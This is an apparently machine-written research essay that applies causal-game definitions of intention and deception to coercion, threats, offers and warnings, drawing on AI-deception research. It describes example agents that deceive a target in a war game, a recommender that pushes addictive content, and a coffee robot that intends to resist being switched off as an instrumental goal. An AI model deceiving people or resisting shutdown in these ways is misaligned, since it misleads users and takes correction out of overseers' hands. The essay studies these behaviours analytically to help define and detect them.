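# Extending causal-game definitions of deception and manipulation to coercion and threats

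## Structural causal games, and one example of a threat, an offer and a warning

Most philosophers now use "coercion" to mean getting someone to do something by threatening them. A structural causal game is a mathematical model that represents a situation with several decision-makers as a graph of causes and effects, where some of the effects are the decision-makers' gains and losses. The two subjects developed separately. Coercion is a topic in moral, legal and political philosophy, and Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* traces most of the modern discussion to a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Structural causal games are much newer and come from research on artificial intelligence. Researchers have used them to define when an artificial agent intends an outcome and when it deceives another agent.

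Those definitions use three elements: the change one agent intends to cause in another's decision, the second agent's beliefs, and the first agent's reasons. Threats, honest offers and honest warnings all seem to involve these elements. A robber with a gun, a builder who quotes a price and a neighbour who reports that the river is rising all try to change what somebody does by telling that person what will follow from each choice. A definition of coercion has to include the robber and exclude the builder and the neighbour.

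A rule against threats that also prohibited warnings would prevent useful communication along with the threats. A method for preventing deception had a similar problem. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested a method that cuts the agent's influence on the other party's decision during training. This stopped the deception, but an agent trained this way does not teach or persuade either. In one of their two games, the agent could earn reward only by informing the other player, and it learned nothing.

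### The parts of a structural causal game

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) built the framework in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* by combining Judea Pearl's causal graphs with the multi-agent influence diagram, a compact way of drawing a game. The result is a set of variables connected by arrows that may not form a loop.

A small war game from Sahbane and colleagues contains every type of variable. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. Its strength is a *chance variable*, since nobody chooses it. The signaller decides whether to defend or retreat, and a second agent, the target, decides whether to attack. These are *decision variables*, and each belongs to one agent. Each agent also has a *utility variable*, a number it wants to maximize. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if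 the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

An arrow into a chance or utility variable stands for causal dependence. An arrow into a decision variable is an *information link*, which means the agent sees the value at the arrow's tail before it chooses. In the war game, the target's decision has a link from the signaller's decision but not from the signaller's strength, so the target has to guess how strong the signaller is from what it does.

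A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses from what it observes. "Attack if and only if the signaller retreats" is a policy. More exactly, if $\mathbf{Pa}_D$ stands for the variables with arrows into a decision $D$, a policy for $D$ is a distribution $\pi_D(D \mid \mathbf{Pa}_D)$, which gives a choice, possibly a random one, for every observation that could come up. Whoever builds the model supplies the matching distributions for the variables that nobody decides. Once each agent has a policy nothing remains open, and the probability of any complete course of events is a product:

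$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(x, d, u) = \prod_{V \text{ not a decision}} \Pr(v \mid \mathbf{pa}_V) \cdot \prod_{D} \pi_D(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D)$$

An agent's expected utility is the average of its utility variable under this distribution.

In a structural causal game, all the randomness comes from separate inputs, and every other variable except the decisions is a fixed function of its parents and its own random input. An assignment of values to all the random inputs is called a *setting*. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a spy who tries to signal enemy submarines into a minefield. In one setting, the minefield is to the east and the signal gets through. In another, the minefield is also to the east but the signal is lost. A setting and a deterministic policy for each agent together fix the value of every variable. We can therefore ask counterfactual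 questions, such as what a submarine would have done in the same setting if the spy had signalled "west". The definition of intention depends on these questions.

An *intervention* is a change made from outside the game that replaces the function determining a variable. A hard intervention fixes the variable's value, so that the signaller retreats whatever its type, for instance. A soft intervention gives the variable a different rule. For example, Ward and colleagues describe a recommender system whose user will watch anything addictive, then model a user without that weakness by replacing the rule that determines what the user watches.

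The effect of an intervention in a game also depends on whether the agents learn of it before they choose their policies. Hammond and colleagues illustrate this with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. University lowers a hard worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2, while a job raises either's by 5. The firm wants only hard workers, but it can see education and not temperament. If somebody sends the worker to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm's policy stays the same, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 if that policy is to hire graduates and −1.5 if it is to reject them. If instead a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this, a degree carries no information about temperament. The firm then does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. To model interventions that agents know about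 when they choose their policies, Hammond and colleagues add nodes for the policies themselves. This extension is needed for threats between agents who cannot communicate.

The last part is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent could raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy. In the war game, it is an equilibrium for the signaller always to defend and for the target to attack only if it sees a retreat. If a weak signaller retreated, it would be doing what suits its type, but the target would attack and the signaller's payoff would be 1 instead of 2. When the target sees a defence, not attacking is the right choice nine times in ten.

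### Threat, offer, warning, bluff

A *response rule* is what a sender has decided to do if the target complies and what it has decided to do if the target refuses. The rule becomes a *conditional proposal* when the sender makes it known in order to affect the target's decision. Threats and offers are both conditional proposals, and people ordinarily distinguish them, as Kiener also does, by whether the target stands to lose or to gain. As working definitions, a *threat* is a conditional proposal to make the target worse off if it refuses, and an *offer* is a conditional proposal to make the target better off if it complies.

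These meanings are only a starting point, because they leave open what "worse off" and "better off" are compared with. Most of the philosophical dispute concerns that comparison, or whether a comparison is the right tool at all.

A *warning* tells the target about a harm that the speaker either does not cause or causes for some reason other than to influence the target. For example, a council that tells residents it will close their road on Monday is giving a warning, because it is closing the road to repair it and not to pressure anyone.

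A *bluff* is a threat that the sender would not carry out. Like a false warning, it is an untrue report of coming harm. In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues that a credible bluff is likely to be a different kind of wrong from an intentionally false warning about harm from some other source, and a greater one. If he is right, a definition of deception that covers both bluffs and false warnings would not fully explain what is wrong with a bluff.

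*Coercion*, finally, is getting a target to comply by means of a threat. This working meaning leaves open whether some offers coerce as well, as Kiener reports that David Zimmerman and Joel Feinberg both held, on different grounds. It does follow the majority view in requiring coercion to succeed. On that view, the target must do what the sender demands and must do it to avoid the threatened harm. In Kiener's example, a robbery victim thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity, so the robber has not coerced anyone. Other theorists, including Grant Lamond, count the attempt as coercion even when the target refuses to comply.

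All five meanings leave out physical force, which older accounts of coercion included. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, the mainstream view from Aquinas to the 1960s covered direct force and violence as well as threats of them. Aquinas wrote of a man dragged against his will, and as late as 1966 the philosopher J. R. Lucas treated imprisonment as the model case. Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, in which someone acts on a person's body, from volitional coercion, in which someone arranges a person's situation so that the person must act to avoid harm. Nozick wrote only about volitional coercion, and the great majority of later accounts follow him in looking at how one agent uses threats to pressure another's will. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, calls this the "pressure" approach and proposes a rival to it.

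The causal graph gives a fairly plain reason for considering only volitional coercion. A sender who uses force bypasses the target's decision. If Alice takes $1,000 out of Bob's bank account, an arrow runs from her decision to his utility, and Bob has nothing to decide. If she grabs his hand and presses it on the "send" button, she has in effect carried out a hard intervention on his decision variable. With a threat, an offer, a warning or a bluff, Bob still chooses. Alice changes what his options lead to, or what he believes they lead to, and he responds using his own judgment. The definition of deception in these games also requires the deceiver to intend an effect on the target's decision, so extending it to coercion requires the coercion to work through a decision too.

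### Alice and Bob

The threat comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value money in proportion to its amount. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 but costs her $500. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The offer and the warning are invented examples, with amounts chosen to be close to those in the threat. In the offer, Alice can do a job that is worth $2,000 to Bob and costs her $500, and she says she will do it if he sends her $1,000. In the warning, Alice is going to burn off her field tomorrow, which earns her $300. The fire will destroy Bob's crop, worth $10,000, unless he spends $1,000 to move it, and Alice loses $200 if the crop burns. She tells him about the fire. Even if the crop burns, she comes out $100 ahead, so she has reason to burn the field whatever he does.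 Alice starts the fire herself, which makes this a harder case than a warning about the weather, but a definition that worked only for harm from other sources would be of little use.

The same graph represents the threat, the offer and the warning. Alice and Bob each have a decision variable and a utility variable. An information link runs from Alice's decision to Bob's, because he hears what she says before he acts. Arrows run from both decisions to both utilities. There are no chance variables, so there is only one setting, and the calculations don't involve probabilities.

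The cases differ in what Alice decides. In the threat and the offer, she chooses between silence and a response rule. With a button and a demand, there are four possible rules: never press, always press, press only if Bob pays, and press only if Bob refuses. The threat is the last of these, made known to Bob. In the warning, she chooses between silence and an announcement. Here the direct arrows from her decision to the utilities represent no effect, because once Bob's choice about his crop is fixed, whether she spoke doesn't change anyone's money.

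The example treats Alice's response rule as a single decision because the threat would fail if she could choose freely after Bob's reply. She appears to act twice, first by making the demand and later by pressing or not pressing the button. *Factors of extortion scenarios* lays out the one-shot case in three steps: the threatener makes a threat, the other party gives in or does not, and the threatener follows through or does not. But if the third step were a free choice, Alice would not press the button after a refusal, since pressing would cost her $500 and bring her nothing. Bob can see this in advance, so he would refuse.

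Game theorists call such a threat non-credible and exclude it with a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium, called subgame perfect equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes this standard as requiring the policies to be in equilibrium in every self-contained later part of the game as well as in the whole game. Successful extortion therefore needs some form of commitment. The simplest way to model commitment is to have Alice choose the whole rule at the start, with no chance to reconsider. This is less of a distortion than it sounds, since a strategy in game theory is already a complete plan for every situation that may arise. There is also a technical reason to have Alice choose only once, since Ward and colleagues define intention for models with a single decision and leave models with several to future work.

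The offer needs commitment as much as the threat does. Once Bob has paid, doing the job would cost Alice $500 and bring her nothing more, so a selfish Alice would keep the money and not do it. Hobbes raised the same problem for contracts in which one side performs first, and thought only fear of a coercive power could solve it. The warning needs no commitment, because Alice wants to burn her field anyway.

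The natural way to model a bluff is to drop the assumption that the rule binds and add a chance variable for whether Alice is committed, which she can see and Bob cannot. If Bob thinks she is committed with probability $q$, refusing costs him $10,000q$ dollars on average and paying costs him 1,000 dollars, so he does better to pay whenever $q$ is above one in ten. Vonk and colleagues instead model bluffing in a game of deterrence, where the deterrer chooses between following through and bluffing, and the adversary chooses whether to attack. Each side loses 1,000 if the adversary attacks and the deterrer retaliates. The game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises: one where the deterrer would follow through and the adversary does not attack, and one where the deterrer is bluffing and the adversary attacks. Their model treats the threat as already made. Alice and Bob's game has to include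 the act of threatening, since the question is what kind of act it is.

The table shows each person's gain or loss in dollars, relative to what they hold before Alice speaks. Complying means sending the $1,000 or, in the warning, moving the crop.

| Case | Bob complies | Bob refuses | Alice stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Alice +1,000; Bob −1,000 | Alice −500; Bob −10,000 | Alice 0; Bob 0 |
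| Offer | Alice +500; Bob +1,000 | Alice 0; Bob 0 | Alice 0; Bob 0 |
| Warning | Alice +300; Bob −1,000 | Alice +100; Bob −10,000 | Alice +100; Bob −10,000 |

The last column assumes that if Alice says nothing, she doesn't press the button or do any job but still burns her field, and Bob, who doesn't know about the fire, leaves his crop where it is.

With binding rules, Alice speaking and Bob complying is a Nash equilibrium in every row. The threat row has a second equilibrium, in which Bob's policy is to refuse if threatened and Alice keeps quiet because she would lose $500 by threatening him. Bob's policy costs him nothing there, because Alice never threatens him. If she did, he would lose $9,000 by refusing, so this equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

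Once Alice has spoken, Bob stands to lose either $1,000 or $10,000 under both the threat and the warning, so he can't tell the extortionist from the neighbour by these figures alone. Alice's payoffs don't settle it either, because she gains from his compliance in every row, by $1,500, $500 and $200 respectively. The offer leads to a deal that suits them both, but so does the threat if we measure from the outcome in which Bob refuses. By paying, he saves himself $9,000 and improves Alice's position by $1,500. *Factors of extortion scenarios* is right, on that baseline, to describe the payoffs of extortion as equivalent to those of bargaining over gains from trade. Most people would still call only the first row coercion. The difference could lie in the payoffs of that game, in Alice's reasons for choosing the rule, or in what Bob could gain from a different policy.

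## Intention as the reason for choosing a policy

To ask whether Alice's reasons separate the threat from the offer and the warning, we need to define acting for a reason using only the parts of a game. Ward and colleagues do this in their definition of intention. They define the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a gardener waters her plants with the intention of making them grow. If the plants were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so their growth is her reason for watering. Philosophers also use the word in other senses, such as a plan for the future or doing something on purpose rather than by accident.

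### One outcome, several outcomes, particular settings

In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

A man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would rather not start the fire, so he intended the payout. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still start the fire for the money, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

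An agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. If the beans were going to be there anyway, a policy that skipped fetching them would do just as well, so the robot intends to get the beans. By the same reasoning, it intends to resist being switched off. AI safety researchers call such outcomes, which the robot pursues only for the sake of the coffee, instrumental goals.

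The simplest version fails when an agent has several reasons. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get the tax deduction. Suppose the gift costs her 6 and each benefit is worth 4, so giving leaves her 6 ahead. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping her money would be worth only 4, so she would still give. By the simple test, she therefore intends none of the three. If she were going to get two anyway, keeping her money would be worth 8, and she would stop giving.

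The second version therefore defines intention using sets of outcomes. The agent intends every outcome in a set if guaranteeing the whole set would make another action just as good and guaranteeing only part of it would not. Any two of the donor's three benefits form such a set, so she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, which she doesn't care about. She doesn't intend that outcome, because any set that is sufficient with it is still sufficient when it is removed.

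The third version also specifies the settings in which an outcome is intended, again using the smallest set that suffices. A spy who signals submarines into a minefield intends them to go east in settings where the mines are to the east, and west where the mines are to the west. If the signal is lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy gets what he wanted but hasn't brought it about. Settings like this, in which the outcome would have happened regardless, add nothing and are left out of the set.

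### The formal definition

Formalizing this requires an intervention that guarantees an outcome in some settings and leaves the variable alone in the others. Ward and colleagues call it a *contextual intervention*. It consists of a replacement function for a variable $Y$ and a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$. The replacement function determines $Y$ in the settings in $\mathbf{w}^Y$, and $Y$ keeps its original function in all others.

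For the definition of intention, the replacement gives $Y$ the value it would take under the agent's actual policy $\pi$. Let $REF(\pi)$ be the *reference set*, a set of policies that the agent could have followed instead, and let $U$ be the agent's total utility. The agent *intentionally causes* the outcomes of the variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $\mathbf{e}$ with $\pi$ if three conditions hold:

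1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $\mathbf{O}$, and a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$ for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$, such that $\mathbf{e}$ belongs to the set of settings of every variable in $\mathbf{O}$.
2. For some policy $\hat{\pi}$ in $REF(\pi)$, $\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}}]$, where $\mathbf{W}$ collects the sets of settings.
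3. No smaller choice of $\mathbf{Y}$ or of any $\mathbf{w}^Y$ satisfies the inequality.

The left side of the inequality is the agent's expected utility under the policy it follows, $\pi$. The right side is its expected utility under the reference policy $\hat{\pi}$ if, in the chosen settings, the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ took the values they take under $\pi$. When the right side is at least as large as the left, those values account for the whole advantage of $\pi$ over $\hat{\pi}$.

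In the recommender example, the user watches anything addictive, but watches other content only if it is of their preferred genre, which is comedy or drama with equal probability. The recommender knows which genre the user prefers and gets 1 if the user watches. Always showing addictive content is therefore worth 1, while always showing comedy is worth 0.5. Guaranteeing that the user watches in just the setting where they prefer drama would raise the comedy policy's value to 1, and no smaller guarantee would do so. Relative to the comedy policy, then, a recommender that always shows addictive content intentionally causes drama lovers to watch, but not comedy lovers, because they would have watched the comedy. Relative to always showing the wrong genre, which is worth 0, it intentionally causes the user to watch in both settings.

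The model in these calculations represents what the agent believes, which is why Ward and colleagues call this *subjective* intention. They illustrate the role of beliefs with an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian is somebody else, so he does not intentionally cause his uncle's death.

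### Causes and paths

If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model (Theorem 7 in the extended version of the paper; the numbering differs in Ward and colleagues' conference version). The notion of an actual cause comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, one event is an actual cause of another if both happened and the second would not have happened had the first gone differently, perhaps with some other facts held as they were. The last clause covers cases with a backup. For example, Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have shattered either way. But if we hold fixed that Billy did not throw, it would have survived without Suzy's rock, so her throw is an actual cause.

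The proof of Theorem 7 is short and doesn't need that clause. Suppose the outcome in some setting in the set would have been the same under the reference policy. Guaranteeing the outcome there changes nothing, so the inequality would still hold with that setting removed, which contradicts the set's minimality. The outcome must therefore differ between the two policies in every setting in the set, so an agent cannot intentionally cause something that it believes it has no influence over.

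Less comfortably, the definition also implies that if Suzy knows about Billy, she does not intentionally cause the bottle to shatter, relative to not throwing, even though her throw is an actual cause of it. This fits the gardener's case, because the bottle was going to break anyway, but most people wouldn't describe a member of a firing squad that way.

By Theorem 10, any outcome that an agent intentionally causes lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. In the garage case, an arrow runs from the fire to the neighbour's car but none runs from the car to the arsonist's utility, so we can tell from the graph alone that he did not intend to destroy the car. If he felt sorry about the car, the graph would have the missing arrow, but he still would not have intended to destroy it, because a guarantee that the car would burn would only make leaving the garage alone less attractive.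 Ward and colleagues also prove a partial converse: wherever such a path exists, there are some functions and probabilities under which the agent intentionally causes the outcome. To establish an intention, we therefore need the payoffs as well as the graph. The proofs of both theorems assume that each variable has its own separate random input.

### The viewer who falls asleep

The definition is a repaired version of the one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). The earlier definition also compared an action with a reference set and required minimality, but it applied the comparison to whole variables rather than to outcomes in particular settings. Under it, an agent intends to *affect* a variable if, roughly, a reference action would be at least as good as the agent's own with the variable fixed at whatever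 value the agent's action would give it. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, the value is possible given the action, and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

The last condition is needed for cases like that of a surgeon whose cancer patient dies during an operation to remove part of a lung, which was the only hope of saving him. The surgeon meant to affect whether the patient lived. Since survival was the better outcome, the surgeon intended survival and not death.

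Ward and colleagues object that the best outcome may be one the agent cannot influence. Suppose the recommender's user falls asleep with the app running one evening in ten, whatever the recommender shows, and that this earns the recommender 2 instead of the usual 1. Showing addictive content is then worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$ on average. The recommender intends to affect what the user does, and the best thing the user can do is fall asleep. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the recommender therefore intends to bring about the sleep, which it cannot affect, and does not intend to bring about ordinary viewing, even though ordinary viewing is the reason it chose the policy.

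The newer definition gives the opposite result in both cases. Showing the wrong genre is worth 0.2, all of it from the nights when the user falls asleep. Guaranteeing that the user watches when awake raises that value to 1.1, which is enough, so the minimal set does not include the sleeping setting.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed part of this problem. They remark that people would say the buyer of a lottery ticket *hopes* to win the jackpot, not that he intends to, and suggest that a definition of hope might count every reasonably good outcome instead of only the best. Ordinary viewing would then count again, but so would the sleep. Applying the test to outcomes in settings instead of to variables deals with both problems, and it removes the need for a separate condition for the surgeon. In a setting where the patient would have died without the operation too, his death doesn't count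 as intended. In a setting where the operation itself killed him, guaranteeing his death would make *not* operating look worse, so the surgeon cannot have intended it.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

So far we have assumed that we know the agent's beliefs and utilities. For a trained AI system we usually don't. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version, Definition 13, which refers only to behaviour. It describes the agent by a *policy oracle* $\Gamma$, a map from each possible intervention on the model $\mathcal{M}$ to the policy that the agent would adopt under it. An agent with policy $\pi = \Gamma(\mathcal{M})$ *behaviourally* intends an outcome if the outcome belongs to a minimal set of outcomes and settings for which

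$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \ne \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|\mathbf{W}}})$$

In words, the agent changes its policy once it would get those outcomes anyway. This version has no reference set because the policy the agent switches to takes its place.

Theorem 14 gives two conditions under which the behavioural and subjective versions agree. The agent must be *robustly optimal*, meaning it adopts a best policy under every intervention. It must also choose $\pi$ over $\hat{\pi}$ only when $\pi$ is strictly better.

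To see why the conditions suffice, suppose the agent switches from $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$ when we guarantee the outcomes. The guarantee doesn't change the value of $\pi$, which already produced those outcomes. An optimal agent would switch only if $\hat{\pi}$ were now worth at least as much as $\pi$, which is the inequality in the subjective definition. Conversely, if the inequality is strict, an optimal agent must switch. If the two sides are equal, it could keep $\pi$, but the second condition rules this out.

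Ward and colleagues apply the test to agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient reason. An agent trained with coins in many places changed its route, so it did intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every minimal set, which they consider infeasible in practice. They also try the test on the language model GPT-4.

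How much such a test shows depends on how close the system is to robust optimality. Definition 13 by itself applies to anything that adapts. For example, a thermostat turns the boiler off if we heat the room by other means, so by this definition it behaviourally intended the room to be warm. An intervention that guarantees an outcome may also alter the agent's beliefs or goals, and the agent may change its policy for that reason.

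A subjective definition of intention starts from the agent's model of the world, which some agents lack. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers systems that learn by trial and error which actions are rewarded, without learning how the world works. It uses R. A. Duff's legal account, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't require planning, so such systems might qualify, though the paper acknowledges that "belief" may be too strong a word for what they have. The behavioural definition avoids this problem in practice, but the theorem that would connect it to the agent's reasons still assumes an agent that responds optimally to every change.

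### Requirements from the law

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys criminal, tort and contract law and draws up twelve conditions that a definition of intent for algorithms should meet. Ward and colleagues check their definition against seven of them. Under these seven, an agent must foresee what it intends, but the result need not be likely. Foresight and causation depend on the agent's own beliefs. Intent doesn't depend on success, it extends to the necessary means, and it covers the results of future actions only if the agent has committed to those actions.

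They claim to satisfy all six, but the claim about success needs explaining. Someone who shoots and misses intentionally causes a death only in the settings where he hits, and those settings make the shot an attempt to kill. The lottery player likewise intends to win in the setting where her number comes up. Ashton wants this result because otherwise people could commit crimes with a low chance of success and go unpunished.

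The remaining condition is that a side effect can count as *obliquely* intended. Ward and colleagues deliberately define only direct intent. The standard legal example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on his own plane for the insurance. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to this case. The payout is worth 100 to the man, and the alternative, going shopping, is worth 1. If he were sure of the payout anyway, shopping would be worth 101, so he would choose it. Under this definition, he therefore intends the payout but not the deaths. Under English law, however, a jury may find that he intended the deaths if they were virtually certain and he knew it.

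For this purpose, Ashton adds a second definition, under which an agent obliquely intends a side effect if the probability of that side effect exceeds some threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action achieves its aim. The second alternative covers the case of a bomb with a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, where deaths are unlikely overall but certain if the plan works. The definition does not use the agent's utility, so oblique intent concerns what the agent foresees rather than its reasons for acting.

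A definition of intention based on reasons must also specify whose reasons to examine. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. Ashton recounts a similar approach by a court in Singapore, where the judges asked what the programmer of a trading algorithm had known and intended when he wrote it, because the algorithm was deterministic. This approach is workable when software does what its author intended, which it does not always do. The first CoinRun agent, for example, aimed for the end of the level even though the game's goal was the coin.

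### The choice of reference set and variables

What an agent intends depends on which alternative we compare its policy with, even when its beliefs and utilities are settled. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who can take either of two jobs, each paying $1,000. The first would impress his girlfriend and the second would please his parents. The money is worth 5 to him, impressing her 3 and pleasing them 2, and the effort of working subtracts 1, so he takes the first job for a total of 7. Compared with not working, which is worth 0, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If only one of these outcomes were guaranteed, not working would still be worth less than 7, but if both were guaranteed, it would be worth 8. Compared with the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would earn the money from either job.

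In another of their examples, choosing the reference set involves a moral judgement. Someone can save George, or save Tom and Jim but lose a good pair of shoes, and he saves George. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George, and sparing his shoes is not part of his intention. He also intends to spare his shoes only if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right reference set. A similar choice arises when the reference policy has to serve as a baseline for the target's welfare.

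Including every alternative in the reference set does not solve the problem. Suppose a philanthropist can fund either five schools and four clinics or two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic at 1, and either programme costs him 1 to run. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, so guaranteeing the schools is enough to make him switch. The definition therefore leaves the clinics out of what he intends, even though he values them as much as the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get this result because they compare the chosen action with the best member of the reference set.

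Ward and colleagues require only that some policy in the reference set satisfy the inequality. If we also check minimality against that same policy, enlarging the set can add intentions but cannot remove them, and the philanthropist again counts as intending the clinics when his policy is compared with doing nothing. A badly chosen small set can still miss many intentions. For example, showing each user the preferred genre gives the recommender exactly the same utility as showing addictive content. If that helpful policy is the only one in the reference set, showing addictive content has no advantage over it, so the recommender that does so counts as intending nothing.

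The choice of variables matters in much the same way. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, a student studies to get good grades and the job that the grades will bring. Studying has a utility of −1 for her, and the grades and the job are worth 10 each. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and under their definition she does not intend to get the job. She does intend to get it if the modeller adds a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that she gets from the grades. The definition of Ward and colleagues keeps the minimality condition, so it has the same problem.

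Accounts of intention from outside causal modelling involve a similar choice. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) represents an intention by the possible worlds that would satisfy it, together with a decision problem that divides the possible worlds into classes. In the approach it discusses, an agent can intend only what can be expressed in terms of those classes. This can also exclude side effects, but whether it does depends on how finely we draw the classes.

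### Several decisions and several agents

The restriction to a single decision matters little for one agent acting alone, because choosing a policy for a long task can count as one decision, as choosing a response rule did for Alice. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) deals with sequences of decisions more directly, proposing a quantitative measure of intention for agents in Markov decision processes, the standard model of multi-step tasks. It describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem.

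The inequality compares two policies while holding the rest of the world fixed, but a second agent might change its policy in response. In the recommender example, the user is a chance variable with a fixed rule. If the user were an agent, we would have to decide whether it keeps its policy when the recommender switches from $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$. In an appendix, Ward and colleagues restate the older definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for two agents and vary only one agent's policy. The definition of a Nash equilibrium uses the same comparison. This convention is natural if the other agent wouldn't notice the change of policy, but doubtful if it would find out and adjust.

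Recent work extends the causal half of the theory to groups. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) convert a causal model into a game in which agents move a system from state to state. They prove that a group's choice of actions was an actual cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, again holding the other agents' behaviour fixed, here to what the causal model prescribes. In their example, a distracted driver approaches an obstacle, and a detection system and a driving assistant are each a cause of the car not crashing. Their games have no utilities, so the result covers what each group caused but not why its members acted.

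## What the definitions of deception and manipulation say about threats

The definition of deception for structural causal games has three conditions. The first is intention, and the other two concern what the target and the deceiver believe. Sahbane and colleagues restate all three in a form that a program can check in a small game.

### Belief and deception

The definition infers beliefs from behaviour because a trained system may be deceptive when asked what it believes. An agent *believes* a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. A proposition here is a statement about the values of variables, such as "the signaller is strong".

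In the war game, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. If the signaller is weak, the target sees a defence and does not attack. It would also not have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

The second half of the test is needed because some agents do the same thing whatever they observe. A target that never attacked anyone would pass the first half for both "the signaller is strong" and "the signaller is weak". Under the full test, an agent has beliefs only about matters that affect its choice.

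A signaller $S$ *deceives* a target $T$ about a proposition $\phi$ if:

1. $S$ intentionally causes $T$'s decision;
2. $T$ believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false;
3. $S$ does not believe $\phi$.

To check the first condition in the war game, we compare the signaller's policy with the honest one, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type. By always defending, it avoids every attack and does what suits its type nine times in ten:

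$$2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 2.9$$

An honest signaller gets 3 when it is strong. When it is weak, it retreats and the target attacks, so it gets only 1:

$$0.9 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 1 = 2.8$$

If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would give the signaller 3.0, more than the 2.9 it gets from always defending. The signaller therefore always defends in order to avoid an attack. It is enough to guarantee that the target won't attack when the signaller is weak, because a strong signaller that defends is already safe. Only the smallest sufficient guarantee counts, so the signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back only when the signaller is weak, which is also the only time the target's belief is false.

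The third condition exempts honest mistakes. Someone who passes on a false report, but would have kept quiet had he known it was false, believes the report by the behavioural test and so doesn't deceive anyone. The signaller in the war game gets no such exemption. It defends whatever its type, so by the same test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can see it. In particular, it does not believe that it is strong. (In their worked example, Sahbane and colleagues write "weak" at this point, which is a slip. Their algorithm has the condition right.)

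Not believing a proposition is a weaker requirement than believing it to be false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes broad agreement that a deceiver must believe the proposition is false. Under the weaker requirement, a salesman who would make the same claim whether or not it was true can also deceive.

### Manipulation, and how it differs from coercion

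Manipulation has no comparably settled definition. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, places it among rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and thinks philosophers still lack a broad theory of it. Carroll and colleagues find that the possible definitions depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but they do not choose a definition either.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. In a causal graph, this requires a path from the system's actions, through the thing it influences, to its utility. Intention has the same graphical condition. A system has an *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without a requirement of intent, a system trying out actions at random could count as manipulating someone by accident.

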